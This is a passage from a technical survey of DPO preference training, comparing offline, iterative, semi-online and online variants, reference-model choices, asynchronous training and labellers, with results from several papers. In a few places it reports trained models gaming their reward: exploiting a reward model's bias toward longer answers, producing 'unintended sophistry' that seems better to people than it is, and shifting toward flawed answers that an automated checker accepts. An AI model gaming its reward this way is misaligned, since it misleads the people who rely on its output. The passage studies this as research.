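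*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises a different objection to the weights. The standard correction for using one model's samples in place of another's is to divide each response's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it. Without this division, responses that the generating model was more likely to produce remain over-represented. WPO omits the division, which is correct only if the generating model gave every response the same probability. Zhou and colleagues' argument avoids this assumption by treating the dataset as a fixed list and considering only how often the current model would produce each entry, but which entries are on the list still depends on the model that generated them. The full correction also requires the generating model's probabilities, which a developer working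 with pairs from GPT-4 may not be able to obtain. In the paper's own experiments, WPO nevertheless consistently improved on DPO.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, with five runs for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo and corrects for length. The win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 20.6 per cent with DPO to 24.4 with WPO, and that of Llama-3-Instruct 8B rose from 28.2 to 33.8. Average scores on MT-bench (80 questions) hardly changed, at 7.36 against 7.37 for Mistral. In direct comparisons on the same questions, however, WPO's answers won about 60 per cent of the time. Without the adjustment for uncertain prompts, WPO reached 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, so the adjustment accounted for more than half of the gain.

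The WPO paper also tested weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while using only the chosen response was consistently worse than WPO and, in most settings, worse than ordinary DPO. This agrees with the squeezing account, in which the damage comes from lowering the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write. WPO gives less weight to pairs containing such text, so part of its benefit may come from avoiding harmful updates rather than from resembling on-policy training.

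Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap to training on the model's own responses. Its derivation suggests one reason, because the imaginary procedure discards every sampled pair that is not in the dataset. In the example with A, B and C, only 6 per cent of the pairs sampled from the reference model consist of A and B, and the rest contain C or compare a response with itself. WPO can give the remaining comparison more or less weight, which changes the speed of training, but training still moves the model in the same direction and stops when the probabilities of A and B reach a ratio of 4:3. The table of logits ends with the same probabilities as before, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.63. C, the response the model writes most often, never receives a weight because it is not in any pair.

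## Iterative, semi-online and online training: how the training responses change

The most reliable way to get C into the pairs is to sample from the model, which writes C 60% of the time. Iterative, semi-online and online DPO all do this in the same loop. They differ mainly in how often they update the weights of the model copy that writes the responses.

### One loop, different refresh rates

The loop uses three copies of the model. The *trainer* $\pi_\theta$ receives every update, the *generator* writes the responses, and the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ appears only in the loss. All three usually start with the same weights.

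1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the generator.
3. Have the labeller score or compare them.
4. Pick a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, and skip any prompt that gives no valid pair.
5. Update the trainer with the DPO loss on these pairs.
6. After every $s$ updates, copy the trainer's weights to the generator. Some versions also copy them to the reference.

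| Variant | Sync interval $s$ | Who writes the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | $\infty$ | The starting model, or other models altogether |
| Iterative DPO | A whole pass through the prompts, often hundreds or thousands of updates | The model as it stood at the start of the round |
| Semi-online DPO | Typically 5 to 100 updates | A recent version of the model |
| Online DPO | 1 | The current model |

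When responses are generated once every $s$ updates, they are on average $(s-1)/2$ updates old when the trainer learns from them. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran iterative DPO on 12,000 prompts in batches of eight, with one pass per round. That gives $s = 1{,}500$, so the last batch of each round came from a model 1,499 updates out of date.

Papers use these names more loosely than the table does. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use "on-policy DPO" for an algorithm that samples a large batch from the current model, minimises the DPO loss on it and then samples again. They acknowledge that this is only partially online.

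### From rounds to single updates

Iterative DPO was in use by the end of 2023. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, credit the method to Xu and colleagues (2023), who had a reward model label the current model's responses. In early 2024, Yuan and colleagues had the model label its own responses, which they called a self-rewarding approach.

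Guo and colleagues used $s = 1$. At each step they sampled two responses per prompt from the current model, used a second language model to pick the better one, and updated the current model on that preference. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models they used, with labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters then compared the result with offline DPO on three tasks.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
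|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

When an automatic judge scored the summaries, offline DPO improved at first and then fell sharply after about 3,500 updates. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. The online model also wrote longer answers, which raters tend to favour, but it still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

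However, the comparison changes both the labeller and the source of the responses. The offline model learned from human labels on other models' responses, while the online model learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on its own responses. When the labeller was as small as the trained model, online DPO lost to offline DPO. The experiment therefore shows that the whole online recipe can work very well, but not how much of the gain comes from which model wrote the responses.

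### What fresh pairs change

In the example with A, B and C, two independent samples from the starting model are the same response 46 per cent of the time, and these pairs give no training signal. Another 48 per cent of pairs compare C with A or B. With a fixed reference, $\beta = 1$ and enough labels, the table of logits now converges to the RLHF optimum instead of making C more probable.

| Sampled pair | Share at the start | Share at the RLHF optimum |
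|---|---|---|
| A with B | 6% | 33% |
| A with C | 12% | 17% |
| B with C | 36% | 12% |
| Two identical responses | 46% | 38% |

Refreshing the generator is not strictly necessary here, because a single, very large dataset sampled from the starting model would contain all three comparisons, and its loss would be lowest at the same optimum. But only 6 per cent of its pairs would compare A with B, the comparison that matters most by the end. With refreshing, that share rises to a third as the model moves away from C, so more of the labels go to the comparison the model still has to learn.

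The direction of each update changes too. Suppose the reference has the same weights as the current model. We sample two responses $y$ and $y'$ from that model, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $y$. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the weighting factor in the DPO gradient is one half. Averaging over the labeller's possible choices, the pair contributes

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(2P(y \succ y') - 1\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)$$

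Both responses come from the same distribution, so swapping them makes no difference on average, and the two gradient terms contribute equally. We can therefore keep the first and double it, which gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2P(y \succ y') - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$. Next, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses is zero, because their probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. So the $-1$ drops out:

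$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -2\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[P(y \succ y')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -2\beta\, \nabla_\theta W(\theta)$$

Here $W(\theta)$ is the probability that a response from $\pi_\theta$ beats one from a frozen copy of the same model. It is one half before the update, and the update moves the parameters in the direction that raises it fastest. This is a *policy-gradient* step, the kind reinforcement learning uses to raise the average reward of responses sampled from the policy itself. The reward here is the win probability. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves a related equivalence for IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and connects it to Nash Mirror Descent, an algorithm based on a game between policies.

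The derivation treats the sampled responses as fixed data, although they also depend on the parameters. Online DPO does the same in practice. Guo and colleagues stop the gradient at the sampling and labelling steps, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the online loss as an average over responses from $\pi_{\theta_-}$, a copy of the model that the gradient does not reach.

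In the example, A beats a response sampled from the starting model 85 per cent of the time, B 65 per cent and C 37 per cent. The first online update therefore raises the logits of A and B and lowers C's. In the dataset that compared only A with B, B won 20 per cent of its comparisons, and training on that dataset lowered B's logit.

This is also why the result fails for outside data. A policy gradient has to weight each response by how often the current model writes it, which sampling from the model does automatically. If the pairs come from another distribution $\rho$, each response is weighted by $\rho(y \mid x)$ instead, and its score is its win rate against other responses from $\rho$. The update then raises the probability of responses that do well against others from $\rho$, whether or not they would beat what the model writes. The $-1$ doesn't drop out either, since $\nabla_\theta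 \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero only over the model's own responses.

A distant reference changes the result in another way. Let $\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is no longer zero. The expected gradient over the model's own pairs becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -2\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\big(P(y \succ y') - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

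The update now raises a response's probability only to the extent that the labeller prefers it more often than the implicit rewards predict. The updates stop when the labeller's preferences match those predictions, even if the model could still raise its win probability. For small $\Delta$, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is about $1/2 + \Delta/4$, and the step follows the gradient of $W(\theta) - \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is close to the RLHF objective. So with fresh pairs, the penalty for leaving the reference model again depends on what the model writes.

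### How the pairs still differ from the model's own writing

The derivation assumes two plain samples per prompt, with every prompt kept. Many implementations sample more than two responses and train on the best and the worst. If no two responses have the same reward, the best of $K$ has a KL divergence from the model's ordinary output of about

$$\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

and ties can only make it smaller. For $K = 8$ this is $\ln 8 - 7/8 = 1.20$ nats, and the same limit holds for the worst of eight. No response can appear among the chosen ones more than eight times as often as the model writes it. Ordinary responses nearly vanish, however, since one of exactly median quality is chosen only a sixteenth as often as the model writes it, and rejected just as rarely.

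When the reference equals the current model, training on these pairs is still a policy-gradient step, but with a different score. If a response beats a fraction $u$ of the model's other responses, its score is

$$K\big(u^{K-1} - (1-u)^{K-1}\big)$$

With two samples, a response at the 75th percentile scores 1 and the best response scores 2. With eight, the scores are 1.07 and 8. Pairing the best of eight samples with the worst therefore makes training depend much more on the extremes. This helps if the labeller is most reliable there, but does harm if the highest ratings come from the labeller's mistakes.

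Answers to mathematics problems are usually either right or wrong, so Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skipped any problem for which the samples were all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ samples include both kinds is $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$. With eight samples, this is 99 per cent for a problem the model solves half the time, 34 per cent at $p = 0.05$, and under 1 per cent at $p = 0.001$. In one of their runs, about half the mathematics problems in each batch were skipped. Problems the model almost never solves are usually skipped, so fresh sampling does little to improve the model on them.

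When the reference equals the current model, the expected gradient on the remaining problems is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so each update raises the log-odds of solving the problem. A small gain in $p$ is weighted about five times as heavily at $p = 0.05$ as at $p = 0.5$, which partly offsets the harder problem being skipped more often.

Sampling temperature makes a modest difference to how closely the training responses follow the model's own distribution. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, which reproduces that distribution exactly. Guo and colleagues used 0.9, as did Kim and colleagues in one experiment. If one token has a probability of 0.90 and the only alternative has 0.10, a temperature of 0.9 changes these to 0.92 and 0.08. Over 500 such choices, the divergence adds up to about 1.2 nats, as much as selecting the best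 of eight responses.

Even in online training, the model does not write the prompts. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on everyday requests to a chatbot, accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Sampling from the current model corrects its behaviour only in states that it can reach from the training prompts. Training on mathematics and everyday requests together gave 57.3 per cent, close to the 58.7 from mathematics alone, and did slightly better on general instructions than training on everyday requests alone. When they trained on the two in turn, the model ended at 33.3 per cent on Math500 if mathematics came first and 54.7 if it came second.

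### A fixed or a moving reference

Step 6 of the loop leaves open whether the reference should move along with the generator. Kim and colleagues argue that it should stay fixed. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the result then becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again, and after $n$ rounds

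$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(n\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is where a single round would end with the penalty reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/n$. In the three-response example the effect is quick.

| | A | B | C | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| After one round | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 38% |
| After two rounds, moving reference | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 71% |
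| After three rounds, moving reference | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 91% |

With a fixed reference, the probabilities would stay at those in the second row in later rounds. With a moving reference, the model eventually writes almost nothing but A, and nine in ten of its sampled pairs contain the same response twice. A developer who wants the highest reward and trusts the labeller completely would accept A every time. But Kim and colleagues want the model to learn the target distribution for a given $\beta$, and a moving reference moves the model past it.

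Their experiments fit this argument, though the effect is small. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0 per cent. Online DPO with a fixed reference scored 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 over three rounds. REBEL, a method that fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward and moves its reference each round, peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. They ran DPO for only three rounds, so its later results are unknown. A better comparison is between REBEL and the modified version that Kim and colleagues propose, which subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds already built into the model. The modified version improved in every round and finished at 44.1, only 1.2 points above the original.

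Fu and Xue tested iterative DPO on Llama 3.2-3B, using the previous round's model as the reference. After each round, a reward model labelled new responses, and they flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. With no labels flipped, the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model rose from 58.2 to 62.0 to 63.9 per cent over three rounds. With one label in ten flipped, it rose from 56.8 to 61.5 and then fell to 59.7. To fix this, they averaged the weights of all the models so far, in learned proportions, and used the result as the reference, which raised the third-round win rate to 68.4. They attribute the decline to label errors that pass from round to round through the reference. But they did not test a reference fixed at the starting model, so the label errors alone could also explain the decline. The averaged reference also helped when no labels were flipped, reaching 70.8, so the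 flipped labels do not fully explain its benefit.

On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite problem, that online DPO with a fixed reference was prone to collapse into extremely short answers, with a drop in accuracy. Updating the reference along with the generator prevented this. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct than its longer ones, so preferring correct answers partly meant preferring short ones, and this preference became extreme in the collapsed runs. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the distribution of response lengths contributed, since it had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones.

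It's less clear why moving the reference helped, because a fixed one ought to hold the model closer to its starting point. Moving it may keep the size of the updates even. With a fixed reference, a pair can weigh almost nothing or up to twice as much as at the start, depending on how far the model's probabilities for the two responses have moved from the reference's. If the reference moves at every update, each pair always has a weight of one half. $\beta$ then only scales the gradient and no longer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

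### Offline, semi-online and online on the same model

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the sync interval $s$ most directly, by varying it on the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model also wrote the offline arm's responses, so none of the differences come from another model's text. They also trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

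The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program checked the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
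| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, and the semi-online and online versions gained another 3.5 to 5.2. Nothing suggests that $s = 1$ is better than $s = 100$. The standard errors are around 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, a set of competition problems, so the ranking of the semi-online and online versions is unreliable. These errors cover only the variation between a trained model's repeated attempts, and results could vary more between training runs.

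However, the gap between offline and online training on mathematics reflects more than the staleness of the responses, because the semi-online and online arms updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline arm kept it fixed. The length collapse showed that this choice can make a large difference by itself.

The instruction-following experiment is cleaner, because every DPO arm kept the same fixed reference. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, scored the responses, and the best and worst for each prompt formed the training pair. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two automatic tests of instruction following, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges.

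| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

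(The headings of the original table are out of order. The columns here follow a second table in the paper that repeats some of the same results.)

Averaged over the two judges, online DPO scored 73.0 on AlpacaEval against 46.3 for offline DPO, and 55.3 against 38.3 on Arena-Hard. Refreshing the generator every five or ten updates gave nearly the same results as online DPO, except that the ten-update interval ($s = 10$) was 7 points behind on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use with these settings. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, one pass took about 32 updates, so an interval of 100 meant about three passes with an unchanged generator.

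Even here, the arms may differ in more than staleness. Over 1,500 updates, training used each prompt about 48 times. If the offline arm reused the same stored pair each time, as offline DPO normally does, the online arms trained on far more distinct responses and labels. Drawing new samples from the frozen starting model on every pass would separate the two effects.

The similarity between online DPO and GRPO on mathematics follows from their gradients. When the reference is updated at every step, each DPO update raises the log-odds of a correct answer. GRPO without its penalty term, in the form Lanchantin and colleagues used, raises the probability of a correct answer. For any one problem, the two gradients point in the same direction on average, so the methods differ in how heavily they weight each problem and in how noisy their updates are. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing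 every correct solution with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO, but neither made a substantial difference.

The mathematics runs showed no sign of serious likelihood displacement. The log-probability of the chosen responses did not fall much, and adding a fine-tuning term to keep it high brought no benefit. This fits the squeezing account, since the rejected responses came from the model itself or a recent version of it.

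The mathematics runs did lose variety. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the *entropy* of the model's next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid \cdot)\, \log \pi(v \mid \cdot)$$

which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. Averaged over the sampled responses, it fell steeply in every mathematics run except offline DPO. That exception may be an illusion, because in the offline arm the frozen starting model wrote the responses on which they measured it. Adding a reward for high entropy did not reliably stop the fall. The loss of variety matters particularly for online training, because a model that gives the same answer each time leaves the labeller nothing to compare. On the everyday requests the entropy fell less, perhaps because a reward model's graded scores leave room for gradual improvement.

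There, the responses grew longer instead, as the model learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards longer ones. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the reward for length when choosing which saved version of the model to keep. The fresh data did not correct the bias, since the same reward model labelled all of it.

DPO training also diverged suddenly in many runs. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so when gradients are close to zero, it can turn noise into full-sized steps. Epsilon is added to the divisor and limits this effect. The experiments used only one starting model, with 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how far the safe range of $s$ depends on the model or on settings such as epsilon.

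### Generating responses while training

Online training takes a lot of compute mainly because the model has to generate so much text. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which took about 256,000 labelled samples. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, sampling eight responses for every prompt in every batch would produce 384,000 responses over 1,500 updates, compared with 8,000 for a dataset that covers each prompt once. A longer sync interval lets the generator write all the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights, but it doesn't reduce the number of responses.

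*Asynchronous* training goes further by running generation and training at the same time. While the trainer learns from one batch, the generator writes the next with slightly older weights. If writing a batch takes 50 seconds and training on it takes 30, doing them in turn takes 80 seconds per batch, whereas doing them side by side takes 50. However, every response then comes from weights that are at least one update old. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied how much staleness training can tolerate. Of the algorithms they tested, online DPO was the most robust to it, and larger models were more robust than smaller ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions 40 per cent faster than with synchronous training, with no loss in final performance. Further measures to save computation reduced performance somewhat.

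DPO probably tolerates old responses because of its loss. A labelled comparison remains valid however old the responses are. With a fixed reference model, its expected gradient is zero once the implicit rewards match the labeller's preferences, regardless of where the responses came from. Old pairs may be less informative, but they still train the model towards the same target.

Policy-gradient methods are more fragile. To learn from an older model's responses, they typically multiply each one by an *importance weight*, the ratio of its current probability to its old one. These weights can become extreme. If one response in a batch of eight has become 148 times as probable and the other seven have not changed, the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 1.1, so the update depends almost entirely on that one response. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*,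 found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts when the gradients of GRPO and similar methods become too noisy. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtract a baseline that minimises the noise. With both changes, training stayed stable on responses up to 128 updates old.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't use any response until the whole group is complete, so finished responses become staler while they wait for the slowest. DPO with best-against-worst selection also has to wait for all $K$ samples, but in the two-sample version each response waits for only one other.

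Training on stale responses can be an advantage if it lets the trainer reuse them. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO in experiments on competition mathematics and programming, and needed significantly fewer samples.

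## Who judges the fresh responses

Offline DPO needs a labeller only while developers assemble the dataset, but online training needs one for every new pair. Sampling from the current model brings the training responses closer to what the model writes, but a reward model fitted to older responses may then have to judge responses unlike those it learned from.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why more of the same data doesn't solve this. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and training finds the approximation that works best on the responses in its data. Once the policy's responses change, a different approximation would work better, and even unlimited comparisons of old responses may not lead to it.

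Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. If every response in its training data has fewer than 100 words, it learns that longer is better and ranks every training pair correctly. Once the policy writes answers of 200 to 300 words, the reward model ranks every pair of them wrongly. A more flexible reward model could represent the peak at 200 words, but the short answers would provide little evidence of where the peak is.

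The policy also drifts towards whatever the labeller scores highly, including its mistakes, because training makes those responses more probable. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the labeller's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Responses grew longer in the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues through the same kind of exploitation of the labeller's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study the problem, which Gao and colleagues introduced. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the data used to train a smaller reward model. Researchers train a policy on the smaller model's scores, then use the gold model to check whether the policy improved. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation, but the problem persisted.

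### The same labeller offline and online

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used small language models to label data for larger ones. They replaced the small model's last layer with a single numerical score and trained it on human comparisons, usually 30 per cent of a dataset. It then labelled the remaining pairs. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO), multiplies each pair's loss by

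$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeller's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is zero when the scores are equal and approaches one when the labeller strongly prefers one response.

Each trained model's result is the percentage of its answers that an independent reward model scored above those of the fine-tuned starting model, so 50 per cent means no improvement. Offline, CW-PO averaged 69.1 per cent across the main experiments, against 65.8 for human labels on the same pairs. A further experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B online, with a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller judging its fresh responses.

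| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Labeller | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with CW-PO | Weak labeller, 0.5B | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Online, with CW-PO | Weak labeller, 0.5B | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Online DPO | Separate reward model, 0.5B | 85.3% | 66.9% |

With the weak labeller, online training did worse than offline training, and on summaries it left the model worse than it started. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to drift, meaning that the online responses differed from those the labeller had trained on. Confidence weighting gave no clear protection, possibly because a labeller can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. An earlier weak-labeller method without confidence weighting scored 56.3 and 44.1 per cent online.

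The size of the loss is uncertain. The offline figures in this comparison match those the paper gives elsewhere for a different model, OPT-13B, while another of its tables lists Qwen2.5-3B at 73.3 and 62.7 per cent. If those are the right figures, moving online lowered the scores by 17 or 18 points. The evidence for drift is also indirect. A plot shows the model's responses lying apart from the offline ones, but Afzali and colleagues did not measure how often the labeller was wrong about the new pairs. Its accuracy was already low, since a labeller of this size agreed with people on only about 63 per cent of unseen dialogue pairs from its own dataset.

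The last row of the table shows that a small, fixed labeller can work well online. Its training data may have suited the new responses better, or its preferences may have been closer to those of the reward model used for evaluation.

### People, judges and answer checkers

People can judge new kinds of response without retraining, but they are slow and expensive. If each label took a minute, the labels for 2,000 of Guo and colleagues' online updates would take more than 4,000 hours, and training would have to wait for them after every update. Human labels therefore suit iterative training with long rounds. People also have biases that a model can learn to exploit. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which RLHF produced answers that seemed better to people than they were.

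A language model prompted to act as a judge is fast enough for online training and doesn't depend on a small set of old comparisons. The judge still stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but its accuracy need not decline. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, using a judge's estimates of whether its answers were right as the reward. These estimates were checked on 25,600 fresh answers against an answer key the judge never saw. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, and longer responses earned no extra reward. This was a short run with a small model, on questions with definite answers.

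For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers. It gives the same result for the same answer whichever model wrote it, so it cannot drift as a reward model does. The program's gaps are fixed, but the policy can still shift toward flawed responses that the program accepts. A check of the final number accepts a faulty argument that reaches the right number, and a set of tests accepts any program whose errors the tests don't cover.

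### The model as its own labeller

In the self-rewarding approach of Yuan and colleagues, the model learns to grade responses from a set of example evaluations, then grades its own. The best and worst responses to each prompt become the next training pairs. Because the same model writes and grades, the grader is updated whenever the policy is, but it may miss the same errors when grading that it missed when writing. Biases can also grow over successive rounds, since a preference for long answers produces longer answers for the next round to choose from.

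Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, avoid the need for grading prompts. Their method, DICE, starts with a model already trained by DPO and uses its implicit reward as the labeller. In round $t$, the latest model $\pi_{t-1}$ writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each response gets the score

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

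The first term measures how much the last round of training raised the response's probability, and the second subtracts a penalty for its length $|y|$. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. DICE mixes these pairs with some from the original dataset and runs DPO again, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the reference.

An idealised case shows what such a labeller can add. Suppose the first DPO training reached its optimum, $\pi_0 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, for some reward $r$ fitted to the original labels. The implicit reward is then $r$ plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose also that we leave out the length penalty and the old pairs, and that the new labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for this reward. The next round then multiplies the model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, as would a second round with a moving reference and an unchanged reward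 model. This can help if the first step was too small, but it adds no information about what people prefer and magnifies any errors in $r$.

On AlpacaEval 2, two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr-7B's length-controlled win rate from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent, and a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B's from 18.2 to 27.6. When the models instead graded their own responses from 0 to 5, Zephyr reached only 14.1 and Llama 21.8. Chen and colleagues suspect that such coarse grades cannot distinguish between responses that are all fairly good. Further DPO on the old pairs alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0 and raised Llama's to 21.0.

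Most of Zephyr's gain in the first round came from the length penalty. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and the model scored only 13.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained only on its own responses. The penalty raised the score to 18.9, and mixing in old pairs raised it to 19.0. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ by performance on the same benchmark, so these scores may be somewhat inflated. They also did not see continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

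There is conflicting evidence on whether the implicit reward is a good labeller. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and separate reward models on the same comparisons. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on data from other sources the separate model was more accurate over 90 per cent of the time. Across five kinds of unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most. The separate model was also the better labeller in iterative DPO with Gemma-2B. After offline DPO, Gemma-2B's AlpacaEval win rate was 10.1 per cent. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the separate reward model as labeller, but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

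Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the hidden embedding of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one phrasing can lower that of another. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these responses, the separate reward models were always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

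Earlier work had suggested, as an explanation, that DPO has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a graph puzzle, where the implicit reward identified correct solutions 99 per cent of the time although the model could not produce a single one. With models trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was again less robust than the separate reward model to paraphrase and translation, but it did as well or better on mathematics and code.

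When Chen and colleagues tested the implicit reward on 500 pairs of responses written by Zephyr, it agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent. A separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6 per cent. This result is surprising because fresh responses to familiar prompts often express familiar content in new words, which should make them hard for the implicit reward to judge. But the pairs came from a dataset that DICE had built from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so the test seems to have favoured the implicit reward by using the pairs it separated most clearly. Chen and colleagues also drew their prompts from the original preference data, whereas Lin and colleagues used new prompts for the iterative rounds.

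### How errors pass from round to round

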